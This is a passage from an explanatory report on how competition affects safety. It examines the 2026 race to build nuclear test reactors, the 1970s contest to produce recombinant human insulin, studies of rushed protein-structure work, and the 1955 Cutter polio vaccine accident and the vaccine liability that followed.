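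Aalo's test shows how much the choice of milestone mattered. In August 2025, the company planned to bring Aalo-X, a sodium-cooled reactor, to criticality by the deadline. On 4 July, it instead started a separate Critical Test Reactor, which it had built in less than eight months. This reactor had a full-scale core but ran at zero power. Aalo plans to have a reactor producing 10 megawatts of electricity in 2027. The test was an achievement, but a company could meet the deadline without showing that it could safely remove heat from a core at full power.

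### What speed earned

By August, investors had rewarded Valar with $1bn in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and the company had secured a $200m credit facility, according to *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (movetheneedle.news, 2026). *A $6B nuclear startup faces a hostile NIMBY crowd* (Wesoff, 2026) put Valar's value at $6bn.

Potential customers were interested too. On 1 July, Valar announced that it would explore building data centres in Utah with the chipmaker Nvidia (Deseret News, *New partnership touts nuclear-powered AI with minimal water use*, 2026). The same day, Valar used Ward 250 to generate enough electricity to run a single Nvidia chip. Aalo also hopes to power AI data centres with 50-megawatt plants.

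A second executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to create a faster approval route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested safely. A company that finished a test early could therefore hope to reach the commercial market early, a more lasting benefit than publicity.

These rewards did not all go to the winner. Valar came second and still raised $1bn, while Radiant missed the date and carried on with a factory meant to build about 50 reactors a year. A fixed deadline, which Aalo met on the last possible day, also creates a different pressure from a race against rivals. An extra week of checks might matter little in March but could make a company miss the deadline at the end of June.

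It is also unclear how much of Valar's money was a reward for speed, since investors may have liked its design or its business plan. That plan, according to NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026), is to put 456 reactors on more than 9,000 acres of federal land near Price, Utah. They would produce about 9.6 gigawatts, or a tenth of the capacity of all existing American reactors. The company hopes to start the first in 2028 and finish the site by 2032.

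Some residents oppose the project, and the federal land agency is still checking whether the application is complete. The American Nuclear Society's news service, reposted in nuclear-news' *Details emerge on Valar's Utah plans* (2026), reported in October that Valar had not begun any public pre-application work with the NRC. The Department of Energy describes its approvals as a way to speed up research on test reactors, so they would be unlikely to cover a commercial site with 456 reactors.

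### The dispute over safety

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told NPR that the race was "essentially an exercise in public relations". He thinks the department's cuts undo decades of safety lessons and take the industry back to the 1950s. He also objects that a working test reactor is very different from one that can produce electricity stably and safely.

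The best reply is that Ward 250 is very small. Its rated power is 100 kilowatts of heat, about one thirty-thousandth of a large commercial reactor's. Size matters because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat as it decays, even after the chain reaction stops. This heat melted the cores at Fukushima. Just after a shutdown, it is around 7% of the reactor's previous power, which is about 7 kilowatts for Ward 250, or the output of a few household heaters, and about 200 megawatts for a large reactor. A very small reactor also contains much less radioactive material that could escape.

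Some of the companies also argue that their fuel makes their reactors safer. Valar and Radiant use small balls filled with grains of uranium, which can run hotter than ordinary fuel and resist melting better. The test sites, at a national laboratory and in the Utah desert, also help with safety. Isaiah Taylor, Valar's chief executive, told NPR that the company was running its test reactor "responsibly and accountably".

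Supporters also think the old approach produced too few reactors to learn from. Nick Touran of Ocean Atomics, a company outside the programme, said it was much better to build small reactors to see whether there is a market than to talk about it for another 40 years.

In a lawsuit that began in December 2024, Valar, two other startups and several states argued that small reactors are so safe, and use so little nuclear material, that the NRC's strict requirements should not apply to them. The states moved to drop out before any ruling, and in September 2026 the companies were still discussing what to do next.

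These replies are fairly convincing for a 100-kilowatt test but much less so for the plants the companies want to sell. NPR reports that each of the planned Utah reactors would produce 25 megawatts of electricity. That would require more than 600 times as much heat as Ward 250 is rated to produce, and hundreds of these reactors would share one site. If each had the 0.03% yearly chance of a serious accident that Dubin and Rothwell assumed for large reactors, the chance of at least one serious accident at the site would be about 13% a year. An accident at a small reactor should do less damage, and the new designs may be safer than the old ones, but the companies would have to demonstrate both.

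The companies may have taken every safety step the rules still required. But competition could have affected safety by giving them a reason to seek weaker rules. Valar's part in the lawsuit fits this, and Taylor was in the room when Trump signed the nuclear orders. The administration had its own reasons to want more reactors, though, so it might have weakened the rules without pressure from the companies.

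### The NRC's new rules

The NRC has been changing its rules for commercial reactors at the same time.

| 2026 | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| March | An optional licensing route for advanced reactors (Part 53) | Final |
| April | A licensing route for microreactors (Part 57) | Proposed |
| July | A 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed |
| July | Dropping the principle of minimising radiation exposure | Proposed |
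| October | Letting applicants use data from government-approved tests | Final |

The last of these connects the test reactors to the commercial market. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* that companies applying for commercial licences can now use analyses and test data from projects under the Energy and Defense Departments. There is a good case for this, because repeating a sound experiment wastes money and real measurements are often better than calculations.

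The rule's effect on safety will depend on how well the tests match the commercial plants. A zero-power test can confirm how a core behaves, but the NRC would still need evidence that the plant can cool itself at full power. The quality of the department's checks also matters more now, because a mistake in one of its tests could affect a commercial licence.

The radiation proposal applies to more than new designs. Under the present principle, plants must keep people's exposure below a fixed limit and reduce it further where they reasonably can. The NRC has applied this principle for 50 years, and other countries have adopted it, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) links the change to a push by Trump.

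Lighter rules could also weaken the strong regulation that, in Hausman's view, has kept profit and safety together at merchant reactors.

### Whether longer reviews made older reactors safer

Benson offers some evidence on whether slow licensing improves safety. He counted the safety events that 115 American reactors had to report to the NRC between 1984 and 2020, such as failures of safety equipment and unplanned shutdowns. He then tested whether reactors that had waited longer for their operating licences later reported fewer events. He controlled for each reactor's age, size and ownership, its builders' experience, and the year.

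Benson estimated that a 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports per month. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 0.27% and 0.51%. Reviews averaged 21 months for licences issued before a 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews, and 82 months for applications made after it. Benson's estimate implies 42% fewer reports for an increase of that size, or a little over two a year for a reactor that would otherwise file four.

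Benson says his method cannot establish cause. Utilities sometimes slowed a review because they were short of money or expected less demand for electricity, so a long review did not always mean close scrutiny. The longest review in his data took about 39 years and was almost certainly for Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, where construction stopped for two decades.

Benson's estimate could also understate the benefit of scrutiny. If regulators spent the most time on badly built reactors, those reactors would have had both long reviews and poor records. Benson could not measure building quality directly, but the estimate stayed at 0.4% when he controlled for construction cost and total building time.

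Only the review for the operating licence showed this link. Neither the time taken to approve construction nor the number of documents that state governments filed during licensing made a detectable difference. Benson suggests that the operating review may matter because it sets procedures and limits for each reactor. He also notes that the events he counted were rarely serious.

Benson's analysis also compares reactors by ownership. Reactors that utilities had sold to merchant generators filed about 17% fewer reports, which agrees with Hausman. Investor-owned reactors filed about 20% more than publicly owned ones, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Benson warns against attributing either difference to ownership.

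Benson studied large, water-cooled plants regulated by the NRC. A 100-kilowatt test reactor has much less to review, so his results don't show how long its review should take. They are a better reason for caution about the commercial licences that may follow, particularly if the NRC shortens its review of how a plant will operate.

### What a few months can show

NPR's September article on Valar mentions no accident at Ward 250. Even if all four reactors have run without a serious accident, there has been very little time for one to happen. If each had run continuously from its first criticality until early December 2026, their combined operating time would be about 1.8 years, which Valar's planned site would accumulate in a day and a half.

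If each reactor had a 0.03% yearly risk of an accident, the four would have a 99.9% chance of getting through that period without one. If the risk were 100 times higher, the chance would still be 95%. An accident-free period is even weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest, because several of the tests ran at zero power and some kinds of accident need a hot core.

The tests show that small companies can build a reactor and start a chain reaction in about a year, which many people in the industry had doubted. They may also have exposed some early defects, since equipment tends to fail most often when it is new or very old. But problems that develop slowly at full power, like the corrosion in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, could take years to appear.

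## Races to be first in molecular biology

The companies building test reactors raced towards a date set by the government. Molecular biologists often race only against each other, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. From 1976 to 1978, three teams competed to make human insulin in bacteria, just as the United States was introducing its first safety rules for genetic engineering. That is a single case, and people still disagree about how much the competition mattered. Races to work out the shapes of proteins are much better evidence of the effects of hurrying, because there have been thousands and economists have measured the results. However, the economists measured the quality of the science, not its safety.

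### Rules for a new technology

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced genes into plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, and put the plasmids into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copied the new genes each time they divided. Biologists call a plasmid used this way a vector.

*E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so some biologists worried that a modified strain might escape and spread a toxin or a cancer virus. After scientists discussed the new methods at a conference in 1973, two of its chairs warned the National Academy of Sciences that hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly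 scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated danger.

RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* attributes the success of this pause to the small number of researchers involved, who shared norms and broadly agreed about the risks. It argues that a pause in AI research would probably fail without similar agreement. The biologists also stopped before anyone was close to selling a product, so waiting cost them little money.

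The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required little beyond normal laboratory practice, while the highest, P4, required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory. Researchers could use only vectors that the NIH had certified, and could not grow more than ten litres of most recombinant bacteria.

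A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, but a private company without such grants had no legal duty to follow them. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, members of Congress introduced 16 bills over the next few years to regulate the research, but none passed.

### Three teams and one gene

In 1976, diabetics injected insulin from pigs and cattle. That May, Eli Lilly, the main American producer, called a meeting that included several teams planning to clone the human insulin gene, according to JDRF's *Genetically Engineered Human Insulin Created*. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that the winner could expect lucrative contracts with drug companies and probably a Nobel Prize.

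*Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) compares the teams using Stephen Hall's history of the race, *Invisible Frontiers*, and interviews with the scientists. William Rutter and Howard Goodman led a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard. Both teams started with natural genetic material, because they wanted to learn how genes work as well as to make insulin. They extracted the messenger RNA from which cells make insulin and copied it back into DNA.

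Genentech mainly wanted a product. Boyer, who also ran a laboratory at UCSF, had founded the company in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. Genentech paid Keiichi Itakura and other chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build the gene from purchased chemicals. The first artificial gene had taken 24 researchers nine years to make, but Itakura cut the time to weeks.

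The choice of method determined which safety rules applied. Experiments with natural human genes required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. According to Stern, the guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could work in a rented warehouse.

| | UCSF | Harvard | Genentech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the human gene | Natural | Natural | Synthetic |
| Who paid for the human insulin work | Eli Lilly | Biogen, a new biotechnology company | Venture capital |
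| Where it took place | A Lilly laboratory in France | Porton Down, a British military laboratory | South San Francisco and City of Hope |
| Result in 1978 | Failed | Failed | Human insulin on 24 August |

### The uncertified vector

The UCSF team took an early lead in 1977 by putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria. Axel Ullrich, who did the cloning, first used a vector called pBR322. The NIH's advisory committee had approved it in January, but the NIH's director had not yet certified it.

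According to Cook-Deegan's chronology, the team learned on 1 March that it had broken the rules. Rutter spoke to the NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with another vector, which the NIH certified on 18 April. On 23 May, Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the earlier breach, which the journal *Science* revealed that autumn.

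The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so fast under such strict rules while the Harvard team was taking considerably longer. The race may well have tempted Ullrich to start early. But the difference between "approved" and "certified" was easy to miss, and Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent. The team gave up its clones and lost about seven weeks waiting for another vector, which a group that cared only about winning would not have done.

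The breach probably did not make the experiment more dangerous, since Cook-Deegan describes the permitted replacement as less safe than pBR322. It is better evidence that competition may have made the scientists less open. Admitting the problem in May would have spoiled their announcement, and they might have lost credit for the discovery.

At a Senate hearing in November 1977, Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned Rutter and Boyer step by step about the events. He warned them that if Congress passed a law, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. The NIH had been poorly equipped to catch the breach. Its office for recombinant DNA had almost no staff and usually kept no records of phone calls, and Stetten forgot about Rutter's call until October.

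In August 1977, Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had used a synthetic gene to make somatostatin, a simpler human hormone. The university had not sent the NIH the usual safety agreement for the experiment, because Genentech had paid for the work.

### Two failed trips and a synthetic gene

Gilbert's team made rat insulin in bacteria in 1978 and then moved its human insulin experiment to Porton Down, in Britain, for a month. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the move to Britain's less strict rules, but Porton Down had excellent containment. Gilbert recalled in an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that the researchers could sterilise the entire laboratory if an alarm went off. Ullrich's trip to France is a better example of a team seeking looser rules, because Stern describes the French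 containment rules as slightly laxer.

Both trips failed, at least partly because the teams had contaminated their materials. The Harvard scientists thought that a dry speck of rat DNA on a glass tube or gel plate had mixed with their human material before they left. After weeks of work in Britain, they found that they had cloned the rat gene again, and they had no time to start over.

These mistakes may have come from haste or from the rules, which gave each team only a short stay in a borrowed laboratory. A team working in its own laboratory could have discovered the contamination and repeated the experiment. The scientists lost their results, but the errors did not put anyone else at risk.

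Genentech's managers pushed for speed. When they decided that shipping material between northern and southern California was too slow, Swanson sent two scientists to City of Hope and told them, "Don't come back until it's done", according to Hall. The company had only twelve employees when it joined the race, and it would probably have gone bankrupt if its few projects had failed.

Yet Genentech's method was plausibly the safest. A synthetic gene contained only the sequence the chemists had chosen, with no unknown human DNA. Insulin has two chains, and Genentech's bacteria made each separately, attached to a much larger bacterial protein. The chemists had to cut the chains free and join them, so the bacteria never produced working insulin.

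A race need not lower safety if the rules make the safer method faster. But the rules may not have decided this race. Genentech chose synthesis partly because it suited a small company that wanted a product. Stern thinks Ullrich would have finished after Genentech even if his work in France had succeeded, while Gilbert's team might have finished at about the same time as Genentech.

### Why companies followed the guidelines

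Drug companies had several reasons to follow the NIH guidelines and generally said they would, although they objected to the ten-litre limit and feared that sharing details of their work would reveal trade secrets.

Breaking the guidelines could have led to a law. Local governments were already acting, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is based, had temporarily banned some of the research. An accident or scandal at one company could have brought stricter rules for all companies, much as one reactor accident threatened every nuclear utility.

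Companies also depended on universities. Genentech did some of its early experiments in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, which had NIH grants it could lose. Lilly needed the government to approve its insulin and the public to accept it. Irving Johnson, a research executive at Lilly, wrote that the project began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale or commercial work, and described the steps taken to make such work acceptable. Lilly started selling the insulin in the early 1980s, and by 1995 it made up over 60% of American insulin sales, according to Stern.

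Compliance was also easy for a company like Genentech, whose method needed only light precautions. Companies might have behaved differently if the guidelines had kept them out of a large market for years. Much of the evidence that they complied comes from the companies themselves, because the NIH did not inspect them.

### Rules that turned out stricter than necessary

The NIH soon began to relax the guidelines, partly because researchers had tested the danger. In the late 1970s, government scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* in a high-containment laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH loosened many of its requirements at the start of 1979 and again in 1980, when it also created a voluntary approval process that protected companies' trade secrets.

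The harms that scientists had feared at Asilomar did not appear. Biologists have since done enormous numbers of recombinant DNA experiments, mostly with ordinary precautions, and nobody has traced an epidemic to them. This record is more convincing than a few years without incident under strict containment would be, because the experiments continued after the strict precautions had largely been dropped.

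This makes it hard to argue that the insulin teams spent too little on safety. If the true danger was close to zero, P4 containment for human insulin genes was probably stricter than necessary, and the UCSF team broke the rules in its breach but did not underspend on safety.

But the teams had to decide on precautions before they knew whether the experiments were dangerous. Suppose an experiment in 1976 had seemed to have a 1% chance of causing $1bn of harm, and containment costing $1m would have prevented it. The expected benefit of containment would have been $10m, so it would have been worth buying even though it would prove unnecessary 99 times out of 100. The absence of harm therefore doesn't show that the Asilomar scientists were wrong to be careful, but it does mean that we can't learn from the insulin race what competing teams do when a danger is real.

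### Measuring races to solve protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of the structures from the period they studied came from X-ray crystallography, in which a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. Growing a better crystal or spending longer on the model can produce a more accurate structure.

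In their model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project, m, to maximise:

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

P is the project's potential, meaning how important a good answer would be. Q(m) is the project's quality after time m, and e^(−rm) discounts later rewards. The scientist has a probability π of finishing first and getting a share a of the credit, and otherwise gets a smaller share b. Working longer raises Q but lowers π.

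Without rivals, π is always 1. P then multiplies the reward by the same amount whatever the scientist does, so important and unimportant projects get equal care. When there are rivals, important projects attract more of them, and each scientist stops sooner to avoid losing, so the most important work should be the most rushed.

Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, using only the first structure of each protein. They measured four things:

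- **Potential** is how often other papers would be expected to cite the structure in its first three years. Hill and Stein predicted this from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it.
- **Competition** is whether two teams were in a race, meaning that the losing team had already submitted a matching structure when the winner's became public.
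- **Speed** is the time between collecting the X-ray data and submitting the structure.
- **Quality** combines how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have unlikely angles.

The quality scores are unusually trustworthy because the archive calculates or checks them itself. The measure of speed is weaker, since it leaves out the time spent growing the crystal.

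Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished these projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Controlling for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A gap of roughly 0.5 standard deviations remained when comparing projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing prominent topics does not fully explain it.

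### A comparison group with less reason to hurry

Publicly funded structural genomics groups provide another check. Their job was to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins so that later structures would be easier to work out. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had much less to gain from being first. If important proteins are harder to solve, the quality of these groups' structures should also fall as the protein's potential rises.

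It also fell among the structural genomics groups, but less steeply. Subtracting their pattern from that of the other scientists leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may also have competed a little.

| Comparison | Chance of a race | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
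| High against low potential, ordinary scientists | +3.8 points | −2.5 months | −0.7 standard deviations |
| The same, minus the pattern in structural genomics groups | – | −4 months | −0.4 standard deviations |
| Human proteins against those of other species | +3.3 points | −2 months | −0.2 standard deviations |

The subtraction works only if importance and difficulty are equally correlated in both groups. This may not be true, because the structural genomics groups mostly solved smaller, simpler proteins. If their important proteins were easier than other scientists' in ways the data don't capture, 0.4 is too high.

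A more direct comparison found almost no difference in quality. Structures that had actually been in a race were 0.018 standard deviations worse than others, with a standard error of 0.028. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, whether or not one exists, and that the study's measure of races includes only those in which both teams nearly finished. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the case against competition depends on indirect evidence.

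In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Among the 309 who responded, those told to expect a rival thought the project would take 11 months, while the others thought it would take 17. The group expecting a rival scored only 3.4% lower on a combined index of planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. If people do what they say, competition makes them much faster and somewhat less careful.

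The prize for winning doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. In an earlier version of a related study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a structure were just 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

### What rushed structures cost

The quality of a protein structure matters to later researchers because designing a drug to fit the protein usually requires detail of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the structures from ordinary scientists were less detailed than this.

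Other scientists later solved the same proteins again and recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. The best version of a structure appeared an average of 4.1 years after the first. An improved structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost of this repeated work since 1971 at $2.3bn to $6.6bn, or $1.5bn to $8.8bn allowing for uncertainty in the cost per structure. The higher figures count every repeated structure, including any no better than the original, so they probably overstate the cost of racing. Hill and Stein do not estimate the benefits of competition, such as the extra effort it encourages.

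These harms come from poor-quality work rather than accidents. A blurred protein structure injures nobody and a later team can replace it, but nobody can undo a release of radiation or a dangerous virus. Scientists in a hurry may also skip a second experiment but keep every precaution in the first. The UCSF team's breach and the Harvard team's contaminated sample were different kinds of failure, and we can learn little about one from the other.

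The evidence is most relevant to safety work that delays a release, such as testing a product for hidden faults. A firm that skips this work gains a head start, as a biologist does by submitting an unfinished structure. But a firm that releases a dangerous product may also face lawsuits, regulators and public anger, which the biologists did not have to fear.

Structural biologists once had a custom that limited races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish the structure without competing. As the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, the custom became too difficult to enforce, and scientists now keep their projects secret from one another.

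## The 1955 polio vaccine accident and vaccine liability

Rushing a medical product can do much more harm than rushing work on a protein structure. In April 1955, the US government licensed six firms to make the first polio vaccine. Some of the vaccine made by one firm, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, contained live virus that paralysed children. Competition between the firms seems to explain only a little of this accident. The lawsuits that followed better illustrate how profit affects safety, because they show what can happen when firms face too much liability instead of too little.

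### How formaldehyde makes the virus safe

Jonas Salk's vaccine consisted of poliovirus treated with formaldehyde. The treated virus could no longer infect anyone, but it still caused the body to make antibodies. Manufacturers grew the virus on monkey kidney tissue, filtered it and treated it with formaldehyde at 37°C for at least six days.

After two or three days of treatment, too little live virus remained to measure easily, so Salk relied on a calculation to estimate how much was left after that. *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, 1956) explains the reasoning. The concentration of live virus appeared to fall in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In the paper's example, it falls a millionfold in two and a half days, to one infectious dose in every half a cubic centimetre. If the line continues, only one infectious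 dose remains in 125 million cubic centimetres after six days, which is enough vaccine for 125 million injections of one cubic centimetre each. Salk wrote that a long enough treatment "guarantees absolute safety".

The virus concentration did not always keep falling along this line. If scraps of tissue shielded one virus particle in 100 million from the formaldehyde, the early measurements would look the same, but the concentration would then level off at one infectious dose per 50 cubic centimetres, or one injection in 50, and longer treatment would not reduce it further. AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history by an association of immunologists, attributes the live virus in Cutter's vaccine to cell debris. Government investigators concluded in August 1955 that the formaldehyde had not inactivated all the virus, but they could not find the exact reasons, according to Time's *Medicine*.

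A manufacturer could not predict from early measurements which batches would fail. Cornfield and colleagues studied 104 batches from one unnamed firm. Twelve still contained live virus when the treatment should have been complete, and their early measurements looked no different from those of batches that passed.

Problems like this were easier to miss in a laboratory than in a factory. The first manufacturing standards came largely from Salk's experience making vaccine in his own laboratories. If a fault affects one batch in ten, there is a 59% chance that five laboratory batches will all be free of it, but only a 1.5% chance that 40 factory lots will be. According to *Salk Vaccine*, a June 1955 newspaper report, the government put most of the blame on a formula that did not suit mass production.

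### Six licences in a day

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, ran a large trial of the vaccine in 1954. It used each lot only after the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the federal Laboratory of Biologics Control had all tested it. Two of the first six lots failed in the federal laboratory and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests, so the foundation delayed the trial by four weeks. These details come from the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the government's account of what went wrong.

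The trial used vaccine from only two firms, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, which had been working with Salk since 1953. Its success was therefore weak evidence that Cutter could make the vaccine safely.

On 12 April 1955, the foundation's evaluator announced that the vaccine worked. The same day, the government issued its first official requirements, a group of consultants recommended licensing, and six firms received licences. The federal laboratory released 13 lots within two days, four of them from Cutter. It could act so fast because the firms had been sending it records and samples since January, hoping to have vaccine ready for the summer.

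The federal laboratory had released 40 lots by 27 April. It had finished its own tissue-culture tests for live virus on only about half of them, and tests in monkeys on six. It approved most lots by reviewing the manufacturer's records, which covered only the lots that the firm wanted to sell. Firms did not have to report the lots they had thrown away.

A simplified version of Cornfield and colleagues' mathematics shows why the missing records mattered. If a lot contains m live particles per cubic centimetre and a laboratory tests v cubic centimetres, the chance of finding none is e^(−mv). If every lot from a factory contained one particle per litre, a test of 500 cubic centimetres would pass 61% of them, and those would be just as contaminated as the 39% that failed. A regulator who saw only the passing lots would think the factory had a perfect record.

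### The toll

The first report of polio in a vaccinated child reached the Public Health Service on 25 April. Two days later, Cutter recalled its vaccine at the government's request. Of 55 paralysed children with complete records who had received Cutter's vaccine, 43 first lost movement in the injected limb.

The Public Health Service compared cases among children vaccinated at the foundation's clinics with the number it would have expected from the previous five years:

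| Manufacturer | Children vaccinated | Polio cases reported | Cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 309,000 | 35 | 5 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 11 | 2 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 29 | 24 |
| Parke Davis | 834,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Pitman-Moore | 411,000 | 2 | 2 |

The children also infected other people. By August, investigators had counted 79 cases among children who had received Cutter's vaccine and 90 among their contacts. Many more people had mild infections. Paul Offit, a doctor, puts the number at 70,000 in his history of the accident, *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (2005). *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, reports 200 people permanently disabled and ten dead. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* also reports ten deaths, but 164 people paralysed and 220,000 infected. The infection totals are rough estimates, because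 most people with polio never become seriously ill.

### How much competition explains

*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Offit's book, stresses that several causes combined, including a process that the manufacturers did not fully understand. The scientific error was probably the most basic cause, and it affected firms other than Cutter. Wyeth's vaccine may also have caused a few cases, and Wyeth withdrew the rest of one lot. In May, two manufacturers that had made a long series of good lots told the government they could no longer get consistent results.

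The error led to an accident because federal testing was weak. Time reported that the virologist Wendell Stanley, at a later trial, called the old tests "grossly inadequate" in light of what scientists had since learned. But some of the danger was visible beforehand, because four lots had failed in early 1954. The government could have kept the three-laboratory system, or at least asked how many lots each firm had discarded.

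Haste also mattered, but much of it had no commercial motive. Polio spreads mainly in summer, so a delay of a few months would have left more children exposed to the disease. The firms also had little need to finish first. In August 1954, the foundation had ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres from five of them, to keep them in production while everyone waited for the trial results. The foundation's programme accounted for about 90% of the first injections. All six firms received their licences on the same day.

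Competition may have made firms reluctant to discard expensive vaccine or to tell rivals about failed lots. But all the firms were competing with one another, so competition cannot explain why Cutter's vaccine was so much worse than Lilly's. A monopoly with the same process and federal tests could easily have made the same mistake.

### Tighter federal control

On 7 May 1955, the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination, even with vaccine from firms whose products had caused no known harm. Like nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, the other manufacturers lost business because of one firm's failure.

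At the end of May, the government required larger and more uniform samples, and more tests at two critical points in production. It also planned to make its requirements mandatory, as they had previously been only guides. In June, it created a separate Division of Biologics Standards, and by July it had assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers' plants. Before releasing a lot, a new committee considered the plant's whole record, including discarded lots, which had not counted before. These changes slowed production, but all six firms publicly supported the revised requirements.

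### Liability without negligence

Families also sued. Anne Gottsdanker was a child when Cutter's vaccine left both her legs severely paralysed. The trial began in November 1957. The jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but held it liable for breaking an implied warranty, an unstated promise that a product is fit for its purpose. Gottsdanker, another child and their parents won a total of $147,300.

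In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. California already let people recover damages from food manufacturers without proving negligence, even if they had not bought the food, and the judges saw no reason to treat vaccines differently. Cutter argued that such strict liability would slow the development of new medicines. The judges thought this argument might have merit if a vaccine had failed to prevent a disease, but gave it little weight when the vaccine caused the disease. They wrote that any exemption for vaccines should come from the legislature.

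This is the strict liability that Shavell's basic model assumes. It gives manufacturers a reason to look for undiscovered dangers, because ignorance is no defence. It also makes them pay for injuries they could not have prevented.

### Why firms stopped making vaccines

The largest wave of lawsuits came in the late 1970s and 1980s, when television programmes, some of them sensationalised, frightened parents about vaccine injuries, and many sued over the whooping cough vaccine. Some manufacturers left the market and the others raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a report by the health policy organisation KFF.

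Offit (2006), in *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine*, argues that the Cutter ruling opened the way for these lawsuits and so drove companies out. He counts far fewer manufacturers over time, although they made more kinds of vaccine:

| Year | Companies making vaccines | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 26 | 5 |
| 1980 | 17 | 8 |
| 2004 | 4 large companies | 12 |

Offit says that mergers explain some of this decline but that most of the companies dropped out. Liability is a plausible reason, but his figures do not show how much of the decline it caused. Nine companies had already gone by 1980, the year he gives for the first whooping cough lawsuits, and companies were still abandoning vaccines in the 2000s, long after Congress had protected them. Offit also thinks the country undervalues prevention, which received less than 3% of its health spending. Vaccines have high fixed costs, so a market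 with modest sales may support only one or two manufacturers even without lawsuits.

Having few manufacturers is also dangerous. In 2004, a manufacturing problem at Chiron led to the withdrawal of all 48 million doses of its flu vaccine, almost half the planned American supply. That year, Wyeth was the only maker of a pneumococcal vaccine for children. Supplies ran so low that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended two doses instead of four, although no trial had tested whether two were enough. If a regulator finds a fault in the factory of a vaccine's only manufacturer, it must choose between a risky product and a shortage.

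Liability can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a vaccine prevents $1bn of illness a year, earns its maker $20m and causes injuries costing $5m, which better manufacturing would prevent for $2m. Without liability, the firm saves the $2m and the injuries continue. If it must pay for the injuries, it spends the $2m and keeps making the vaccine. But if courts also make it pay $30m a year for illnesses the vaccine did not cause, it stops production, and society loses the $1bn annual benefit.

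Heyes argues against the nuclear liability cap on the grounds that an industry should have to cover its full cost. This argument is weaker for vaccines, because vaccinated people also protect those around them, who pay the manufacturer nothing.

### The 1986 compromise

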